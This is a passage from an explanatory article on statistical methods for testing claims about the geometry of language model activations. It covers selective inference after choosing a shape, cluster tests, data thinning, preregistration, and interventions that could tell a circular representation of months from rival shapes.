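p = [Φ(U/s) − Φ(t/s)] / [Φ(U/s) − Φ(L/s)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the example, L is the runner-up's score and U is infinite. Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures*, apply the same scheme to methods that add variables one at a time, and provide software for it.

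The method also covers correlated scores, and the p-value depends heavily on the correlation. Suppose every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for shapes fitted to the same prompts. Lowering the winner's score by 1 then lowers the expected scores of its rivals by 0.9, so its lead shrinks by only 0.1. The winner at 2.5 would stay ahead of the runner-up at 2.3 until its own score fell to 0.5, so L is 0.5 and the p-value is 0.02 instead of 0.58. The p-value would be 0.09 with a correlation of 0.8 and 0.007 with a correlation of 0.95, so a rough estimate of the correlation leaves the p-value very uncertain.

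The analyst can keep more power in two ways. In data carving, which Fithian and colleagues propose, the analyst chooses a hypothesis on part of the data and tests it on all of it, conditioning only on the choice. This is more powerful than ordinary data splitting, which discards the first part after the choice, but it requires harder calculations. Alternatively, the analyst can add random noise to the scores before choosing, then test with the original scores. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the runner-up's noisy score is 2.3. Conditioning on a noisy score above 2.3 restricts the winner's original score less, so the p-value for an original score of 2.5 falls from 0.58 to about 0.26. However, the noise will sometimes lead the analyst to choose a worse shape.

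### Clusters found in the data

Statisticians working on this problem have studied clusters more than any other geometric structure. Biologists routinely group cells by gene activity and then use the same measurements to test which genes differ between the groups.

An ordinary test can strongly support clusters that don't exist if the same data suggested them. Suppose 100 points come from a single standard normal distribution, so there are no clusters. K-means, a common clustering method, assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. With two centres, it splits these points roughly down the middle. The upper half averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. That difference is eight standard errors, so an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵.

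Splitting the sample doesn't fix this. The analyst could find the boundary with one set of 100 points and test it on another, but each new point would still be assigned to a group by its own value, so the new points above the boundary would again average about 0.8 and those below it about −0.8. In simulations reported in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) clustered a training set, assigned each test point to a cluster according to its nearest training points, and found that an ordinary test on the test set still produced far too many false positives.

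The problem disappears if the analyst assigns points to groups using something other than the activations. Suppose that in half the prompts, dates appear to form four seasonal clumps. The analyst can define each clump as a range of dates, assign the remaining prompts by their dates, and test whether the groups differ. The same works for a ring, since the date determines each prompt's intended position. Ordinary splitting is therefore valid for the labelled shapes in the calendar example, but not for clusters without labels.

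For unlabelled clusters, Gao and colleagues calculate how often the two cluster means would be at least this far apart among datasets that produce the same two clusters. Their method has three steps:

1. Move the two clusters closer together or further apart along the line between their means, leaving everything else unchanged.
2. Find all the distances at which the clustering algorithm still returns the same two clusters.
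3. Compare the observed distance with its distribution under the null hypothesis, truncated to those distances.

In one of their illustrations, the cluster means were 4 apart and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance above 2.8. In the example with 100 structureless points, neighbouring points near the middle are about 0.025 apart, so the two halves can typically move only about 0.025 closer before a point changes sides. Allowing for this raises the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 0.37.

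Gao and colleagues developed their test for hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Chen and Witten extended it to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022). Neufeld and colleagues applied a related test of single genes to 1,999 blood cells of two known types. An ordinary test found that 800 of 1,000 genes differed between the two clusters at the 0.01 level, while the conditional test found 686. The gap is modest because the cell types really differ, and selection does the least harm when the signal is strong. On cells of a single type, the conditional p-values were reasonably close to what chance would produce. But small changes in how the reviewers assembled those cells made the results much worse, and the method was also sensitive to the random starting point of k-means.

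Even a valid test of this kind doesn't show that clusters exist. It rules out noise as the only reason the groups differ, but the algorithm may still have cut up something continuous. If activations were spread evenly around a ring, k-means would cut the ring into arcs with different means, and the test would correctly reject the hypothesis that the means are equal. An analyst would be wrong to take this as evidence for seven separate weekday clumps.

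### Choosing which dimensions to plot

Before a ring can appear, the analyst has to choose which directions to plot, usually the first few principal components. Noise has principal components too, so it is worth testing which ones reflect real structure.

*Selecting the number of principal components* (Choi, Taylor and Tibshirani, 2014) derives exact tests for how many components to keep, assuming normally distributed noise. *Inference on the proportion of variance explained in principal component analysis* (2024) examines testing after an analyst has used the elbow rule, which keeps components until the curve of explained variance flattens out. In its simulations, an ordinary test worked well for the first component, which the rule always keeps, but gave more and more false positives for later components, because the analyst tests those only when the data make them look important. *Principal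 component analysis in econometrics* (2025) proposes a procedure that doesn't assume normal noise but relies on approximations that hold only in large samples.

Karkada and colleagues predict that a ring of months comes with ripples in further dimensions. These tests could help determine how many of those ripples can be distinguished from noise. They can't establish that the first two components form a ring, because a flat, filled disc would also have two strong components.

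### Making two datasets out of one

Another approach is to create two noisy copies of every data point and use one copy to choose and the other to test. Suppose a measurement X has an unknown mean μ and normally distributed noise with a known variance σ². The analyst draws fresh noise Z with mean zero and the same variance, and computes X + Z and X − Z. Both have mean μ and variance 2σ². Their covariance is

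Cov(X + Z, X − Z) = Var(X) − Var(Z) = σ² − σ² = 0

If X and Z are normal, X + Z and X − Z are independent because their covariance is zero. The analyst can therefore examine X + Z in any way, including by eye, and an ordinary test on X − Z remains valid. Each copy has twice the variance of the original, so the analyst loses as much precision as by splitting a sample in half.

This is the simplest case of data thinning. It avoids the problem with sample splitting because each point appears in both copies. The analyst can cluster the points in the first copy and keep the same groups in the second, without using the second copy to assign them. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) extends the idea to other kinds of data, including Poisson counts. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) extends it further and proves that yes-or-no data, such as records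 of whether a sparse-autoencoder feature is active, can't be thinned.

Leiner and colleagues proposed a broader method in *Data fission* (2021). It allows the two copies to be dependent as long as the analyst knows the distribution of one given the other. The method can handle yes-or-no data, but Neufeld and colleagues report that the tests can be surprisingly difficult and that standard software can't perform them.

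The weakness of thinning is that it requires knowing the variance of the noise. If Z has only half that variance, X + Z and X − Z have a correlation of 1/3. With 100 structureless points, the two groups that k-means finds in X + Z would then typically differ by about 2.7 standard errors in X − Z, which looks significant. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) points out that X + Z and X − Z are independent across a whole dataset only if the dataset contains no true clusters. If there are clusters, the relevant variance is the variance within each one, which the analyst can't estimate without already knowing where the clusters are.

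When Neufeld and colleagues thinned data from blood cells of a single type, the tests gave too many small p-values, probably because the counts didn't follow the assumed distributions. Thinning also adds random noise, so two analysts with the same data can find different clusters and test different hypotheses.

### Applications to neural networks

The closest work to the geometry of activations is *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* by Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026). They passed gene measurements through a small neural network, clustered its outputs with k-means, and tested which genes differed between the clusters.

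Mizui and colleagues use a network with rectified linear units, which output either zero or their input. Such a network follows a single linear formula within each of many regions of its input space. They move the data along a line and find each stretch on which both the network's formula and every step of k-means stay the same. They then combine all the stretches that lead to the observed clusters. Using only the stretch that contains the real data would also be valid, but the test would lose a lot of power.

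They applied the test to 1,500 immune cells of a single type, divided into three clusters. At the 0.05 level, an ordinary test found that between 426 and 717 of 1,000 genes differed, depending on which two clusters they compared. The selective test found between 34 and 99, when about 50 would be expected by chance if there were no differences. It found between 279 and 699 when the data contained three real cell types, so it could still detect differences between them.

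Other researchers have applied selective inference to the outputs of neural networks. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (2020) tests regions that a network has marked in an image. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) tests the parts of a graph that seem to drive a network's prediction. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) is closer to interpretability, since it tests which groups of hidden units carry information about a class. It tests large groups first, then tests smaller groups within them only if the larger group's result is significant. This controls the familywise error rate through ordinary multiple testing rather than selective inference.

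No published work appears to apply selective inference to the shape of a language model's activations. The method of Mizui and colleagues wouldn't transfer directly, because it tests differences in the inputs, not in the geometry of the outputs. It also assumes that the inputs contain normally distributed noise, but a language model's input is text, which can't vary continuously.

### How well the assumptions fit activations

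A frozen language model gives the same activation for the same prompt every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. It therefore has no measurement noise, and any randomness has to come from the choice of prompts. If an analyst uses one fixed sentence for each of the seven weekdays, there is no sampling, and the only natural source of a p-value is shuffling the days. If the analyst draws prompts at random from a large set, the "noise" is everything about a prompt other than its date, such as the names and actions it mentions.

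That noise is unlikely to follow a normal distribution. A template with ten possible actions may produce ten clumps instead of a smooth cloud. The noise's covariance is also unknown. With 3,072 coordinates, a covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 500 activations. Gao and colleagues prove that overestimating the variance keeps their test valid in large samples, though it reduces the test's power. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) also addresses unknown covariance, but again for clusters.

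The choice of shape is also hard to express as constraints. K-means compares squared distances, which lead to quadratic inequalities that a computer can solve exactly. The stress score of Tiblias and colleagues uses unsquared distances, and the projection changes whenever the activations do. Newer methods avoid explicit constraints. *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026) uses random sampling when the selection event is too complicated to describe. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives a formula for the winners' distribution without describing the event, provided the scores are normally distributed.

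The most workable version would probably ignore the individual activations and use only the seven scores. If the analyst generates many independent sets of prompts and scores every shape on each set, the average scores will be roughly normal. Their covariance matrix has only 28 distinct entries, which the analyst can estimate from the variation between sets. But an analyst who can generate that many sets can also choose the shape on half of them and test it on the rest, which requires far fewer assumptions. Selective inference is more useful when nobody can collect more data, for example when a researcher has stored activations but the model is no longer available.

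None of this helps with a ring that the analyst noticed in a plot. Every conditional method requires knowing which other datasets would have led to the same test, and nobody can say exactly which plots would have looked like a ring to that analyst. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that methods that use the full data both to choose and to test a hypothesis are unlikely to suit one that came from ad hoc, unrecorded exploration. The analyst could replace the visual judgement with a rule, such as testing for a ring whenever the circle has the lowest stress, or could split the prompts or thin the activations and explore one part freely. All of these have to be done before looking at the data. Adding noise after the analyst has seen all the activations doesn't remove the plot's influence on the choice of hypothesis.

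## Confirming the chosen shape on new data and by intervention

An analyst who noticed a ring in a plot can still test it properly, as long as the test uses activations that weren't used to make the plot. New prompts are easy to generate, but deciding in advance what data would refute the claim takes more thought.

### A plan fixed before the data exist

Preregistration means depositing a dated, public plan before collecting the data. For the calendar, a plan might contain the following:

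- The claim is that a circle fits dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct better than its named rival, the semicircle.
- The layer, token position, number of dimensions, ridge penalty and score are those chosen in the exploratory stage.
- The data are prompts from ten newly written templates. Each template gives one number, the circle's lead over the semicircle.
- The claim passes if the average lead is significantly above 0.1, and fails if it is significantly below 0.1. Anything else is inconclusive.
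- The analyst drops a template if the model answers it no better than chance.

The plan should also justify the number of templates. Suppose the true lead is 0.144, the average over the seven models of Tiblias and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across templates. Ten templates then give about 80% power at the 0.05 significance level. But a lead used to choose the circle is probably somewhat inflated. If the true lead is 0.12, the same power requires about 40 templates.

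Further tests can change more than the wording, and a loss means something different in each case.

| What is new | Claim that a win supports | What a loss suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the old template | The first result was not a fluke of the sample | The original claim was probably wrong |
| Templates | The circle does not depend on one phrasing | The circle belongs to one kind of question |
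| Concepts, such as hours or compass points | Models tend to represent cyclical concepts as circles | The claim holds for dates only |
| Model families | The circle is common across language models | The claim holds for some models only |

A concept such as people's ages, for which the circle should not score best, is a useful control. If the circle scores best there too, the score is probably biased towards circles.

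### A preregistered study of digit boundaries

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) followed a plan of this kind to test whether activations for numbers jump where the numbers gain a digit, between 9 and 10 and between 99 and 100. One template set the distance between two numbers to the difference of their logarithms. The other added 1 to that distance whenever the numbers lay on opposite sides of the boundary. Cacioli registered the predictions, a criterion for success and rules for when a test would not count, then correlated both templates with the distances between activations in six models from five families.

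| Registered prediction | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The jump template fits better at most of the main layers in most models | Supported | It did so at all of those layers in all six models |
| Crossing the boundary adds distance beyond the logarithmic gap | Supported | It explained a further 5–27% of the variance |
| Base and instruction-tuned versions look alike | Supported | The jump template's advantage was 0.032 and 0.023 in two versions of Llama-3-8B |
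| Some models show the jump but cannot report the boundary | Supported | Llama, Mistral and Phi |
| Temperatures show a similar jump between cold and hot | Not supported | The smooth template fitted better in all six models |
| Four predictions about how well models tell numbers apart | Could not be evaluated | Models were almost perfect or at chance |
| No jump at the control positions, 15 and 150 | Counted as holding | None at 15, a small advantage at 150 |

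The rules mattered most for the four predictions that Cacioli could not evaluate. Four models chose the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time, which left no room for a boundary to improve accuracy. Another measure, the models' confidence, was higher across the boundary in five of the six models. The registered rule kept Cacioli from presenting this as the predicted effect, which would have been easy without a plan, and the paper reports it separately.

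The registration also shows that Cacioli predicted a jump for temperature. There was none, and Cacioli now treats its absence as major evidence that the jump for numbers comes from how they are written. That may be right, but the interpretation came after the result and needs its own test. Without the registration, readers would probably have taken temperature for a control that worked as intended.

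The plan was weaker on the control positions. The prediction was that the jump template would not fit better at 15 or 150, but at 150 it fitted better in all six models, by 0.012 to 0.042. Cacioli calls this negligible and suggests that the boundary at 100 may have affected the fit at 150. But in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the advantage was 0.017 at 150 and only 0.023 at the real boundary of 10. A minimum effect size in the plan would have settled whether 0.017 counts as a better fit.

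### Exploring first and registering afterwards

With stored activations, an analyst can fit every shape in minutes, see which fits best, and then register a plan to test it. If the test reuses those activations, registration provides no safeguard, and readers can't detect the reuse from the timestamp. Exploring first is legitimate if the test uses new prompts, though the analyst may have learned which templates favour the best-fitting shape and could register those.

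In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz makes a related argument that applies even to researchers who follow their plans exactly. Results often depend on small design choices, and journals reward novelty, so teams have an incentive to register whichever design seems likely to produce something new. A drug company, for example, can register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. Maziarz calls this pre-hacking. Even if no team chooses its design strategically, when 20 teams each run one honest, registered test of an effect that doesn't exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a significant result at the 0.05 level.

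Plans also leak in practice. Maziarz cites a survey in which about half of preregistered psychology experiments failed to report every registered hypothesis.

In work on language models, the best way to ensure that nobody has already explored the activations is to name a model that doesn't exist yet, such as the next open model from a particular developer. An analyst can also let someone who favours the semicircle write the templates, or draw the templates at random from a large pool. Journals can accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, which removes much of the reward for a surprising result. These steps don't stop 20 teams from testing 20 variants. To account for that, readers need to see all the registered studies, including the failures, or one study that runs many reasonable designs side by side.

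### Why fit does not show use

If the circle passes all of these tests, the activations for dates reliably form a ring. But a fit only describes what an analyst can read out of the activations, so later layers might not use the ring.

A good fit can still describe the wrong shape. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text to predict line breaks. A linear regression on the activations predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so an analyst who tried only a straight line would have had little reason to look further. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions.

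In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Cacioli pushed activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers, and measured how much the model's confidence changed when it compared two numbers. The change was 0.621 at layer 5 but only 0.018 at layer 16, even though the jump in the geometry is strongest in the middle and later layers. Choosing the layer with the best fit would have selected one where this intervention had almost no effect.

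Tiblias and colleagues found that models were more accurate on tasks where the best shape fitted better (Spearman's ρ = 0.513, p = 0.017), and they offer this as evidence that the models use these shapes. The evidence is weak because the correlation appeared only in the three Llama models that performed above chance, and the p-value matches treating 21 combinations of model and task as independent. The fit scores also depend heavily on the task, since clusters of seasons fit far more tightly than circles of dates in every model. If the tasks with tight clusters are also the easy ones, that alone could produce the correlation.

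### Three interventions, and whether they test the shape

Interventions are much better evidence of use, but most of them test something less specific than a shape.

Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's first-layer activations at the last token of each date, confining the noise to the subspace that their method had fitted. They tested the model on three tasks that required reasoning about dates, seasons or times of day. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the fitted subspace had only two dimensions. The same kind of noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect until that subspace had about 100 dimensions.

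The model therefore depends on something in the fitted subspace, but this test can't identify its shape, because noise in a plane damages a circle and a semicircle alike. The noise would even damage twelve unrelated vectors, one per month, because the fitted plane is built from the differences between them. The random subspace is also a weak control, since two random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space contain on average less than 0.1% of the activations' variation. A stronger control would be a subspace of the same size that predicts something else about the prompt, such as the person's name.

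David and Fomin used activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with an activation from another. They gave a model a scrambled calendar, asked which day follows a given day, and replaced that day's activation with another day's. If the model uses that activation to identify the day, it should output the substituted day's successor. Gemma-31B did so in every case, across 42 ordered pairs of days and two scrambled calendars. When the prompt used the normal calendar, the same substitution produced the normal successor every time. A random vector of the same length produced the expected answer 14% of the time, which is chance for seven days.

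This result clearly shows which activation the model reads and how context changes the way the model uses it, but it doesn't test whether the days form a ring. Substituting Thursday for Monday replaces everything about the day at once, so a model with seven unrelated vectors and a lookup table would behave identically. David and Fomin acknowledge that their experiment locates the day but not the geometric direction that encodes it.

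The steering experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues come closest to testing a shape. They compared steering along the fitted curve with steering along the straight line for weekdays, months, letters and ages, taking 50 steps along each path. At each step they measured how far the model's output probabilities were from a second curve fitted to its ordinary answers.

| Concept | Deviation along the curve | Deviation along the straight line |
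|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the ordinary answers. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, both values were lower, at 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

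Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary of this work for general readers, adds that steering along the straight path can make the model predict words that aren't weekdays. If the weekdays lay on a straight line, the straight path from Monday to Friday would pass through the days in between. It doesn't, so these results are good evidence that the weekdays don't lie on a line.

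They are much weaker evidence for a closed ring. The curve for weekdays and months is closed because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it with a function that always produces a closed curve. It also passes exactly through every average, so a path along it to Wednesday passes through the average activation for Tuesday. A chain of straight segments through the same averages would do the same, and so would an open arc, except on paths that cross the join.

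### An intervention on which the shapes disagree

A sharper test needs a place where the two shapes predict different outputs, which for the circle and the semicircle is the end of the year. Moving one month past December leads to January on a circle, but on a semicircle it leads away from all the months, with December still the nearest. Following a fitted ring can't distinguish the two, because a curve drawn through January's average will produce January whatever the true shape is.

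Midpoints avoid this problem. The analyst asks questions like "What month is four months after January?", averages the activations for each answer, and inserts the point halfway between two of those averages. If the model's answer depends on which month is nearest in the fitted subspace, the candidates make the following predictions:

| Midpoint inserted | Circle | Semicircle | Line | Twelve separate clusters |
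|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and July | June or July | June or July | June or July | June or July |
| December and January | December or January | No month favoured | June or July | December or January |
| January and July | No month favoured | April | April | January or July |

If the months lie in order along a semicircle, January and December are at its two ends, so their midpoint is the centre, which is equally far from every month. On a circle, the midpoint of January and July is the centre, which is also equally far from every month. On a line, the midpoint of December and January falls in the middle of the year.

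The second row separates the circle from the semicircle and the line, and the third separates it from clusters. The last distinction won't be perfectly sharp, because the ripples that Karkada and colleagues predict would pull the midpoint of January and July back towards those two months. An analyst should therefore compute the predictions from the full fitted curves and register them before running the test.

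The first row can't distinguish between the shapes, but it shows whether the test works. If the midpoint of June and July produces neither month, the intervention has probably pushed the model into a state it never reaches naturally, and the other rows can't be interpreted. The plan should treat that outcome as "not evaluable", as Cacioli's did for accuracy at the ceiling.

### Controls and corrections for interventions

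Testing a shape by intervention involves as many choices as fitting it. An analyst who can intervene at 28 layers and three strengths has 84 versions of one experiment, and the simplest correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.0006. Tiblias and colleagues added their noise to the first layer because later layers showed weaker effects. They suggest that the information has already spread to other tokens by those layers. This is plausible, but they still chose the layer partly by its result.

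David and Fomin fixed nine depths in advance and published the whole sweep, but their summary across models reports each success rate at its best depth. With 84 trials and a chance rate of 14%, the best of nine independent depths would average about 20% by luck. That is far too low to explain rates near 100%, but it would matter for a model that scored 25%.

In the midpoint test, the analyst can limit the search to the midpoint of June and July, choosing the layer and strength at which it most reliably produces June or July. The analyst then tests the other two midpoints only at that layer and strength, on new templates. The expected result for June and July is the same under all four shapes, so this choice doesn't favour any of them.

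The number of controls also limits the evidence. Cacioli compared the digit direction with ten random directions of the same length. With ten controls, a rank-based test can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 0.09. The effect at layer 5 was about 70 times the random average, which is convincing without a p-value, but a smaller effect would need hundreds of random directions.

Repeated measurements are a problem here too, because the 42 ordered pairs of weekdays come from only seven days, and one unusual activation for Sunday affects twelve of them. Separately written templates are better blocks for a statistical test. If the circle's prediction is more accurate than the semicircle's in nine of ten templates, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.02.

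### When no amount of data decides

Some rival explanations fit every observation equally well. Statisticians call this non-identifiability, and it differs from having too little data. For example, the weekdays might form a continuous ring or seven separate states. Prompts that mention only whole days never produce an activation in the gaps between days. A million more such prompts would give very precise estimates of the seven average activations, but those averages are the same under both hypotheses. Gupta and colleagues therefore had to intervene in the gaps.

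Even interventions may not be enough to confirm a shape. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used two methods to look for every valid explanation of networks small enough to search thoroughly. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

First, they searched for parts of the network that could do the whole job alone, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each part as a set of logic gates that matched its activations, and found an average of about 536 valid interpretations per part, or 45,543 in total. Second, they took two different algorithms for the same function and searched for places in the network where each could be running. A placement passed only if intervening on the internal values changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They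 found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to about 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one valid reading. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the reduction levelled off after four functions.

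These are toy networks, and the explanations are algorithms, not shapes. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the ambiguity isn't confined to the smallest cases. They suggest that researchers could accept an explanation that predicts and controls behaviour, even if it isn't unique. Researchers who want more could require that an explanation also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

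For the calendar, the test is to remove the ring and check what the model can still do. A model might represent the months as a ring in one subspace and as a simple order in another, and use both. An intervention that confirms the ring would not rule out the order. Tiblias and colleagues saw a hint of something similar. After they added noise to the fitted subspace at the date, later layers still formed a roughly organised shape at the end of the prompt, so either some information about the date had survived or the model had rebuilt it from elsewhere.
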